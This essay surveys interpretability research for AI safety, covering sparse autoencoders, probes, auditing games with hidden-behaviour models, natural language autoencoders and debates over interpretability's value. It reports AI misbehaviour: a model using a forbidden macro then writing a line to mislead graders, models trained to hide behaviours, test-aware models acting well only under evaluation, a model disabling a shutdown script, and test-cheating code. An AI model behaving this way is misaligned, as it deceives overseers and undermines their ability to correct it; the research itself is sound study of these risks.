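Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a problem it had chosen in advance. In a March 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared how well SAE latents and a linear probe could detect harmful user requests to Gemma 2 9B.

The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. A probe can use every dimension of the activation, so it may fit coincidences in its training data. A detector built from a few meaningful latents should be less likely to do this. To test this, they trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on about 3,900 from other collections.

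They also disguised some of the prompts. Some contained *jailbreaks*, which are additions meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request, for instance by asking it to play a role. The training prompts contained four jailbreaks, and the unfamiliar prompts contained two others. Some harmless prompts had harmful wording, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

The team scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not fit even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 latents fitted them and did well on new prompts of the same kinds, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs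 further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was reconstruction error. The team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations and measured how much the score fell:

| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts, familiar kinds | Unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

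The loss is negligible on prompts like those in the training set and 16 to 27 times larger on unfamiliar ones. An auditor who checked the reconstructions only on familiar prompts would wrongly conclude that they had preserved everything relevant to harmful intent.

The dictionary also helped the researchers find a flaw in their data. While preparing it, they noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The researchers removed this and similar differences before running the comparison. This helped the linear probe too, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs.

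The team acknowledges that one task is not much evidence about SAEs in general. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a wide range of datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They chose difficult conditions where they thought SAEs should help. SAEs occasionally did better on individual datasets, and Smith and colleagues describe the advantage as limited to cases with badly corrupted labels and possibly those with very little data. Kantamneni and colleagues also could not find a way to combine SAE detectors with ordinary ones that consistently beat a combination of ordinary ones alone.

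Researchers also found simpler ways to do what SAEs had seemed good at, including spotting misleading patterns in a dataset. For example, a researcher can train a linear probe, search ordinary text for the passages that activate it most strongly, and check whether they relate to the intended concept. If the probe has learned to detect question marks instead, these passages should contain them.

Smith and colleagues mention two other comparisons with different results. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, found that linear probes beat SAE detectors at recognizing deception. An Anthropic team found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse when the detectors used each latent's strongest activation anywhere in the prompt. Together, these results led DeepMind's team to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

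### Steering with latents

A latent that detects a concept poorly may still control a model well. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and control on two Gemma 2 models. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the labels of existing SAE latents, so each concept was supposedly already in a dictionary.

For steering, each method had to make the model work a concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model rated the answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read as fluent English ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

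$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f},$$

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. This matters because it is easy to make a model mention a bridge in every sentence if the answers don't have to make sense.

Simply asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning (further training on examples). SAEs were not competitive. Nor were they competitive at detection, where one of the best methods was also one of the simplest. It averages the activations over texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average over texts that don't:

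$$w=\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{\text{with}} h\;-\;\frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{\text{without}} h .$$

The direction $w$ then serves as the detector. Wu and colleagues used only 144 labelled examples per concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the labels were partly to blame. They labeled latents with the tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, instead of using a language model's descriptions. A latent that fired often in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in others got that label. They kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each. For several of the sites, the latents steered about as well as the fine-tuning method in AxBench, but prompting was still better.

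This is good evidence that some latents affect the model as their labels suggest, but it doesn't show whether a typical latent does, because the procedure selects the most promising ones. When Jørgensen and Hansen took 100 random latents with their existing labels, the results were about as poor as those in AxBench. The random sample matters more to an auditor who needs every label to be right. The better labels also required texts that people had already tagged, which don't exist for a concept that nobody has thought of.

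Prompting is also an odd method for an auditor to compare with steering. Developers train models to follow instructions, so it's unsurprising that prompting works, but an auditor learns nothing from a successful prompt about the directions in the activations. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents a form of "controlled damage" that is unsuited to commercial use but helpful for testing whether a label is correct.

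### What a probe has to be told

A linear probe has a large advantage over an SAE when researchers know what they want to detect, because it is trained on examples of that concept to find a direction that separates them from everything else. An SAE has a limited number of latents to cover everything in its training data, and it is trained to reconstruct the model's activations, whether or not its latents help detect harmful requests.

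Suppose that the best direction for detecting harmful intent is an equal mixture of 20 of the dictionary's directions, all at right angles to one another. The similarity between that direction and the best mixture of $k$ of the 20 is

$$\sqrt{k/20}.$$

A single latent reaches only 0.22, and five reach 0.5. The probe can learn the whole mixture at once. If part of the relevant direction lies in the reconstruction error, a detector built from latents cannot recover that part.

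Smith and colleagues consider several explanations for their results. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, so that even a perfect dictionary would have no single latent for it. The model may instead represent harmful intent simply, but the SAE may have learned it badly or missed part of it. The dictionary may also represent misleading patterns as clearly as the real one, so that choosing a few latents does not filter them out. They suspect that several of these explanations are true. If the first is, a problem that an auditor cares about may have no single entry in the list of features. A better dictionary might fix the other two problems.

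These results don't show that a probe can replace a dictionary in the search for unknown problems, which was Olah's original purpose. Someone has to choose a concept and collect examples before training a probe. A developer could easily do that for requests to build a bomb, but before the auditing game, nobody would have collected examples of a model exploiting the biases listed in an imaginary Oxford paper. A dictionary requires neither step, so it can reveal features nobody was looking for. The question-mark latent is a small example.

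Feature dictionaries can find unexpected things, but they may not do so more reliably than other tools. The fairest test would be to give auditors many models with different hidden problems and compare what they find with and without a dictionary.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues published in February 2026, comes close to that test. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters its users, one favours Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and one gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

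The team made four models for each behaviour, for a total of 56. It taught the behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. One of these methods was more effective than the other.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end of each investigation, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, for 896 investigations per set.

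The SAE tool ran the model on 50 general questions that an investigator might ask and reported the latents that fired most strongly. Much of this output was noise, so the team filtered out tokens where the latents had no common theme. Among the other tools, one made the model continue raw text, one made it write the user's next message, and one, called prefilling, supplied the opening words of its answer. In the strongest versions of these tools, a helper model wrote a wide variety of inputs for the agent.

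| Tools available to the agent | Games won |
|---|---|
| Chat and text continuation, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Chat and writing the user's message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs provided little benefit on any of the four types of model, though they helped in particular cases. One model that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession was secretly sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 games by chatting. It succeeded in 8 with SAEs, because latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to probe the model's views on AI policy. But with a helper and either text continuation or prefilling, it succeeded in 15.

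The agent failed to use some of the useful evidence it received. For a model that cheats on programming tasks by writing code that only passes the tests, the SAE tool reported latents for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent does with it the *tool-to-agent gap*. A stronger agent might close some of this gap, so an auditor might be able to learn more from a dictionary than these results show.

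The test may also make auditing look too easy. Implanting a behaviour with brief extra training changes only a small part of the model, and these changes can be easier to see than problems that develop gradually. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession, agents won only 22.2 per cent of games on average across the tools. No tool improved on chatting by more than about 2 percentage points.

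Some of the models in this collection may not behave as described. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them against criteria set in advance, and only 7 passed. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. The ordinary model was Qwen3 14B, which suggests that the 13 were the Qwen versions that Sheshadri and colleagues released alongside the Llama ones. In their own checks, every Llama model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

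### Translating activations into sentences

A dictionary can show only the concepts it contains, and someone still has to work out what they mean. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says the outputs of SAEs and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves" and introduces a method that describes a single activation in ordinary sentences, without first building a dictionary.

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a short text $z$. The reconstructor reads only the text and produces an estimate $\hat h$ of the activation:

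$$h\;\longrightarrow\; z\;\longrightarrow\;\hat h,\qquad \mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 .$$

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both begin as copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, so that the verbalizer writes readable text from the start. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for text that lets the reconstructor recover the activation. The trained NLAs explained between 60 and 80 per cent of the variance.

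This loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even to mean what it appears to mean, so the two models could develop a private code. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the texts' ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information.

Falsehoods are a bigger problem. The texts often mention details that are not in the input, and this did not become less common with training. For an activation from a passage about the Korean Joseon dynasty, an NLA might produce a text that cites a historical source the passage never mentions. Claims were more often correct when they described the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens, so researchers read the texts for recurring themes. Researchers can check claims about the input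 by looking at the input, but they can't check claims about what the model is thinking this way.

When the researchers repeated the rhyming test on Claude Opus 4.6, the NLA's text at the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" mentioned a rabbit. They edited the text to replace the rabbit with a mouse, changed related words to match, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between the two to Claude's activation changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

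Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also repeated the auditing game, this time with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general data, without any of the invented documents about Oxford. With the NLA, the agent could find the root cause of the model's behaviour even without access to training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found that the NLA described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models.

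The SAE did not reliably improve the agent's results, whatever other tools the agent had. The SAE's dictionary had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but lacked the most important feature, one for the idea that connects them.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The NLA began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it already contained knowledge of the invented paper, as it would in an audit of a real model. The researchers had extended the scoring rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because the earlier rules seemed to undervalue it. NLAs trained on a later layer found individual biases but did not mention reward models. An agent that could search the text from the first stage of training often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and in those cases the NLA did not help.

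An NLA cannot replace a complete list of features in an argument that a model will never do something, because it describes what is active on one input and does not explain how the weights turn one representation into another. It may also miss information that the model cannot put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger that other methods can detect. NLAs are also hard to use on long transcripts. Each activation needs about 500 tokens of explanation, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens would need about 5 million, and the researchers consider much longer transcripts impractical.

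### Internal evidence in system cards

Companies publish a *system card* with a new model to report how they tested it. Anthropic's cards have included evidence from inside the model, particularly about whether it detects that it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it detects a test, the result is a poor guide to how it will behave with real users. The 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered this kind of test detection.

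Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, Anthropic used NLAs to look for such awareness when the model did not mention it. One test gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning expressed no suspicion. But an NLA text from the same response described the scenario as constructed to manipulate the model.

Nobody can directly observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measurements changed when they should. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted it as aware if any of the 50 NLA texts referred to a test. On ordinary coding sessions, 4 per cent of responses counted as aware, and those came from conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Making the prompts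 more realistic tended to lower the rate. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested moved the rate in the expected direction.

These rates can be used to compare tests, but not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model stated it, probably because the 50 sampled tokens missed the sentences that mentioned it. A low rate therefore does not show that a model is unaware of being tested.

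Internal evidence also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. NLA texts suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

In another case, a tool was rigged to return 492 for a sum, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA texts referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the conflict but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported part of this account by showing that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool.

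The 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview found that, during a training task, the model used a macro (a stored sequence of commands) after being told not to, then added a line to its program stating that it had not used one. The NLA texts described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, although the model had written nothing about misleading anyone.

These findings identify particular problems and suggest causes, and the researchers looked for independent evidence before accepting an explanation. The findings do not show that the audits caught every problem. In January 2026, Anthropic tested its wider audit procedure, which uses much more than interpretability. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it,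 and did not flag two harmless ones.

The three saboteurs were not trained to conceal what they were doing, and Treutlein and colleagues rightly claim only that their audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic. Even for overt saboteurs, three successes out of three are weak statistical evidence, because an audit that caught only 37 per cent of them would still catch three in a row about one time in twenty.

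### What a model is ready to say

Another way to avoid a full catalogue is to look only at the part of an activation that the model can use in deliberate reasoning. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have such a part. The idea comes from a theory that a small share of brain activity is available for speech, planning and other flexible uses, while most processing remains automatic.

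The researchers developed the *Jacobian lens* to find this part in a model. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. According to a summary of the paper, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures the average effect of activations on the model's eventual output across many contexts. The result shows which concepts the model is ready to put into words, even if it doesn't mention them. The researchers call the representations that the lens identifies the *J-space*.

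*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), locates the J-space in a band of intermediate layers. Once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it still wrote fluently and interacted normally but lost some of its more complex abilities.

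The J-space could make it easier for an auditor to investigate the claim about deliberate deception. Olah's stronger definition of deliberate deception includes an aim to persuade someone. If planning of that kind has to pass through the J-space, an auditor could watch a much smaller part of the activation than a dictionary tries to cover. But a model could learn a habit of misleading people that works automatically, as its grammar does, and never enters the J-space.

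## The case for and against making interpretability the main route to safety

The last premise of enumerative safety is that auditors can finish in time to affect decisions about a model, at a cost developers will accept. Even if they can, other work might do more to make AI safe. People who argue about this often treat three claims as one: that safety requires interpretability, that interpretability would be enough for safety, and that the next researcher should work on it. Someone can accept one and reject the others. For example, interpretability could be essential to safety and still attract more researchers than it can use.

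### A target for 2027

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for giving interpretability priority in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He traces many of the risks of AI to developers' ignorance of how their systems work. Developers who can't see why a model acts as it does struggle either to rule out deception and power-seeking or to find firm evidence of them. Amodei thinks this may be why the debate has become so polarized. He says talking to the model helps only a little, and compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He also hopes that looking inside models would let developers block jailbreaks systematically instead of discovering each one by trial, as they do today.

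His long-run aim is an "MRI for AI", a checkup that would very probably find a wide range of problems. Developers would use it as doctors use a scan, before and after treatment. This is a weaker aim than enumerative safety, because a scan that finds most problems can't show that a model will never do a particular thing.

Amodei would bet strongly on reaching this point within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. He also says Anthropic is aiming for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. But he thinks AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If they do, and the scan takes five to ten years, it will arrive three to nine years after them. Amodei argues that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability.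 That would close only some of the gap. He adds that partial progress would still help, since each advance lets developers diagnose more problems.

In February 2026 Anthropic committed to using interpretability in its checks of new models in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", with a target date of 1 October. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of such commitments, records only moderate confidence in this part of the goal, but high confidence in the parts that didn't involve interpretability. In an October update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) retired the whole goal while it reconsiders which goals are most effective for alignment. It reported that all its recent system cards include evidence from interpretability, but gave no measure of how much this evidence had added.

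Dropping this goal leaves in place the 2027 goal of reliably detecting most problems, but published results are still far from achieving it. In the auditing games run by Sheshadri and colleagues, even the agent with the best set of tools missed the hidden behaviour more than 40% of the time.

### Keeping up with new models

Anthropic published its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024 and released the model's successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June. An auditor who needed several years to understand every latent would finish long after most users had moved to a newer model. Less ambitious audits can also be too slow. Anthropic warned that there may not be enough time to apply interpretability techniques to a new frontier model before its release. Even under the retired goal, Anthropic could use a new model internally for a while before completing the audit.

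Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its AI systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in several fields, including AI itself. The company is concerned that AI progress could then outrun safety measures. By 15 January 2027, it plans to publish policy options for governing the speed of AI development or explain why it has decided not to.

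Researchers can reuse their methods and software on each new model, but the labels are harder to reuse. Even two dictionaries for the same model can share fewer than half their latents, so a dictionary for a different model would probably need mostly new labels.

The dictionaries also take a lot of computation. If a complete set took more computation than training the model, as Templeton and colleagues expected, the audit would more than double the computation a developer uses for each model. A competitor could use the same extra computation to make its model more capable.

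*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* sets a lower standard by reducing the dispute over undetectable deception to two practical questions: whether dangerous deception or a way to catch it will come first, and whether screening will take few enough resources to be practical. A good test for deception could meet this standard without a full catalogue of the model's features.

### Handing the catalogue to AI researchers

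One person would need 1,000 years to label Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary. 10,000 AI agents working at the same speed around the clock would need about eight days, and they could label a billion live latents in just under two years. AI could therefore take over much of the labour if its work was good enough.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, doesn't expect current lines of research to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems. He makes an exception for a future in which vast numbers of AI systems research the problem, because he can't predict what they would find. They might inspect every latent in detail. But he suspects they would be more useful for overseeing other AI systems directly.

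There is already some evidence that AI can speed up safety work. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past the classifiers that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. In 2026 it compared an automated system with these outsiders on eight questions, each tested against three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 tests and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while people had taken weeks to months.

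This result is impressive, but finding ways past a classifier is unusually easy to automate. Anyone can check an attack by trying it, and one success is enough to reveal a weakness. A label for a latent is much harder to check, and a safety claim fails if a single important label is wrong. In Tan and colleagues' tests, capable agents chose latents that they should have ruled out based on their own measurements.

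By the time AI systems can do interpretability research on this scale, they could probably also speed up the development of new models, which would give them more to catalogue. Auditors would still have to decide whether to trust the AI systems doing the research.

### Whether safety requires it

The usual argument that safety requires interpretability is that a sufficiently capable deceptive AI could say whatever its overseers wanted to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. Nanda once accepted this argument and now rejects it. He thinks people who make it apply a strict standard to behavioural tests but not to interpretability. Researchers who look inside a model also miss things, and they have no true list of features to check their work against. A capable model might also learn to organize its computations in ways that their tools can't read.

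Nanda also expects behavioural methods to improve. Overseers could edit a model's written reasoning to include the conclusion that nobody is testing the model. They could also ask many copies of a model the same question and look for inconsistencies, since the copies can't coordinate their answers.

The main alternative to looking inside a model is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Another model can read it and flag suspicious plans. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie predicted in 2023 that the first AI systems with roughly human abilities would have to write out any plan complicated enough to be catastrophic. He put the chance of this at about 60 per cent, though the researcher who had proposed the idea put it at 20 per cent.

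Segerie therefore favours safety by design. Developers would keep models reasoning in ordinary English and avoid training that might teach them to hide messages in the text. They could also build a capable system from several weaker models that exchange messages in English. If this worked, overseers could read what the models wrote and would need to study activations much less.

Reading a model's reasoning can work well. Nanda's team studied Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down while it was solving maths problems. This looked like resistance to human control, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. The researchers found and tested this explanation without needing to examine the model's activations. When they told the model that the shutdown took absolute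 precedence, it always complied.

In September 2026, however, OpenAI reported that written reasoning had become harder to monitor. If this continues, overseers will have more reason to read activations directly. They wouldn't necessarily need a complete list of features to do so, since they could use a linear probe or a natural language autoencoder. Developers could also try to keep the reasoning readable, as Segerie suggests.

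Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on the GPT-4 dictionary, makes a longer-term argument for full understanding. He compares studying a model's behaviour to debugging a program by having it print messages, which each reveal only a little and can mislead when taken together. A proper debugger can show a programmer several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI to differ a good deal from today's models, and developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

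One objection is that no person could hold all the details of a large model in mind. Gao's programme might need only someone who can answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But to be certain of an answer, that person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which brings back the problem of coverage. This is also hard in practice, because when researchers switch off one component, others sometimes take over its work. If Gao settled for answers that are better supported but not certain, he would no longer be aiming for full understanding, and his programme would look much more like the practical work he contrasts it with.

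### Weather, brains and language models

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that researchers can reverse engineer large models, or that safety requires it. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare a language model to the weather or the brain, where huge numbers of weakly connected parts produce behaviour that no part has alone. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and psychologists don't add up the contributions of neurons.

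They also make a more specific argument about compression. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can use might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. Such an explanation could describe the model's main tendencies but would have to leave out most of the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

This is a strong argument against relying on short explanations. It is weaker against enumerative safety, which allows an enormous list of features, provided that people can understand each one and a program can check how they combine. But the objection about unusual cases still applies, because dictionaries tend to miss rare features.

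Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticize the field's record, describing several methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. One example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a model's decision. Some of these maps hardly changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random numbers. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months analysing how a 70-billion-parameter model did one task, and the components the team identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

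They would rather start from high-level patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called *representation engineering*. Researchers using it have made models more honest and more resistant to attacks. But they usually choose a concept first and then look for its pattern. This has the same drawback as a linear probe, which can't detect a problem nobody has thought of.

Christopher Potts of Stanford University replies to sceptics of this kind in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on those. He has also seen researchers dismiss neural networks and reinforcement learning as dead ends before both became central to AI. These are good reasons to keep studying networks. But biologists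 rarely have to prove that an organism will never do something, so their success gives little support to the hope that interpretability can provide such guarantees.

### Whether it would be enough

Understanding a system perfectly doesn't make it safe. Segerie points out that people understand atomic bombs very well, but the bombs are still dangerous. At least half the risks on one list from the Center for AI Safety don't directly involve deceptive AI. A developer might understand its model completely and still sell it to someone who misuses it.

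Nanda recommends treating interpretability as one of several layers of defence. Each layer has gaps, but a dangerous model gets through only if every layer misses it. He suggests a highly reliable system of safeguards might have a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe, but doubts that current lines of research will produce such a system for superintelligent AI, with or without interpretability.

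How much a layer adds depends on whether it catches what the others miss:

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{tests miss})\times P(\text{internal check misses}\mid\text{tests miss}).$$

Suppose that behavioural tests miss 10 per cent of dangerous models and an internal check misses 60 per cent. If the two fail independently, only 6 per cent of dangerous models get past both. If the internal check is good at finding models that behave well only because they recognize tests, it might catch 90 per cent of those that the tests miss, and only 1 per cent of all dangerous models would get past both. But if the check catches only models that also fail the tests, 10 per cent still get past both. An auditor can learn which case applies only by trying both methods on models with known problems.

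Anthropic's experience with another safeguard shows how hard this can be to judge. The company added a review of its later-stage training data to look for conflicts with the principles its models are supposed to follow. The review found nothing that existing checks weren't already catching, and Anthropic no longer runs it routinely. The review may have been redundant, or there may have been nothing left to find.

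Interpretability could even make a developer less careful. Segerie describes spending five hours on the mechanisms of small transformers and coming away with a false sense of understanding. He also worries that companies could use interpretability research to make their other work seem safe. The damage depends on how badly people overestimate the audit. Let $p$ be the chance, before the audit, that a model is dangerous, and let $s$ be the share of dangerous models that the audit catches. If the audit never raises a false alarm, then after it finds nothing the chance is

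$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s)+(1-p)}.$$

Suppose the probability $p$ that a model is dangerous is 10 per cent before an audit. If the audit catches 95 per cent of dangerous models and finds nothing in this one, the risk falls to about 0.6 per cent. If it catches only 40 per cent, the risk is still above 6 per cent. A developer who mistakes the weaker audit for the stronger one underestimates the remaining risk by a factor of 11.

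Nanda is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it is safe, and he thinks finding nothing is weak evidence of safety. If developers train a model against an internal detector, the model may learn to avoid triggering it while keeping the behaviour the detector was meant to catch.

### Insights that make AI more capable

Interpretability research may also help developers build more powerful AI. In 2023 Segerie argued that insights into networks are easier to use for improving abilities than for improving safety, because researchers have clear measures of ability but lack good measures of safety. He warned that once interpretability became really useful, its results might be too dangerous to publish.

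Some of Potts's evidence supports this worry, though he offers it in defence of the field. He lists cases where analysing networks led to better ones, and most of the improvements were in performance. The discovery of induction heads, components that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, led to improvements in an alternative to the transformer. Research on how transformers track word order helped enable models to read much longer texts.

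Potts admits that he has no success story for safety. He gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic in 2025. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and its standing instructions, without finding a circuit responsible.

In a later review of his post, Segerie says he was probably wrong to call interpretability harmful overall. He expects useful sparse autoencoders to do little to make AI more capable, and says interpretability seems better at removing abilities than adding them. But he wouldn't be too surprised if interpretability research eventually led to a new kind of AI that needs much less data.

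The danger would probably grow if the field came closer to its most ambitious goal. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that if researchers could reduce a model to a short explanation, they could perhaps build a far simpler, more efficient version of it. Partial tools such as probes carry less of this risk because they reveal much less about how the model works.

### Where the next researcher should work

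Even someone who thinks interpretability is essential might want the next researcher to work on something else. In 2023 Segerie thought that too many newcomers were choosing interpretability. At the end of one training course, 14 of the 16 research projects were about it, and in one series of hackathons, the interpretability events drew about three times as many participants as the others. An organizer of the course replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering skills. Segerie wanted more people to work on regulation, on tests for dangerous abilities and on explaining the risks to the public. He argued that enough coordination among companies and governments could prevent a catastrophe, but no amount of interpretability could do so alone.

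In his later review, Segerie keeps most of this advice but concedes that he undervalued scientific understanding and that interpretability might yield better ways of controlling models. He still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that did better than ordinary methods on a realistic task. *Critiques of Interpretability*, a textbook chapter from CeSIA, the French AI safety centre he co-founded, similarly objects that interpretability tools rarely give insights people can act on.

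Interpretability researchers have also moved away from the field's most ambitious goal. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it no longer aimed to reverse engineer networks completely. It now chooses a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. It had spent much of 2024 on them, judging its progress mostly by how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active latents. It later thought this measure had taught it little about what the latents were useful for. It learned more from tests on particular tasks, where sparse autoencoders often did worse than simpler methods.

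Nanda's team takes its main example of useful work from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They didn't need a complete list of features, and steering with latents from a sparse autoencoder did no better than this simple direction. The direction might also have contained something that caused the bad behaviour, although the team doubts this.

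Nanda's team suspects that networks combine some clean structure, which explains the most important parts of their behaviour, with a long tail of messy special cases. The team is content to leave the special cases unexplained, or to look for limits on what they can do, but enumerative safety requires explaining them.

Gao thinks it is too early to give up on the ambitious version of interpretability. In 2022 a study explained one simple behaviour of GPT-2 Small with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. His team's weight-sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't exact, because his team trained new models instead of explaining an existing one. He next wants to build a fully understandable model about as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI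 released in 2018, and use what he learns from it to build a larger one.

He also rejects the idea that progress in ambitious work can't be measured. Every existing explanation scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker ones that they can make harder as methods improve. These tests give the field a goal, but the zero scores show how far it is from supporting a safety claim.

Others object to asking for a practical use in advance. Nobody could have described the uses of electricity before understanding it, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its applications. The argument is sound, but it would support almost any basic research, so it gives little help in choosing between interpretability and another subject. Nanda's team accepts that undirected work may produce the most important discoveries, and some members would give such work more weight than others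 would. The team thinks researchers already do plenty of it because they enjoy it.

Another criticism is that practical tasks could crowd out understanding. Researchers who study a model's internals do extra work, but if others judge them only by results, they compete with people who skip that work. The projects that survive will then be those that improve a score, whether or not they explain anything. For example, natural language autoencoders can help an agent win an auditing game, although nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which words.

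This is a real risk, but researchers can reduce it by choosing tasks that require understanding. In an auditing game, for example, the researcher has to explain a hidden objective. Researchers can also test predictions based on their explanation of a mechanism. One interpretability team at Anthropic uses measurable tasks mainly as a final check and otherwise follows its curiosity.

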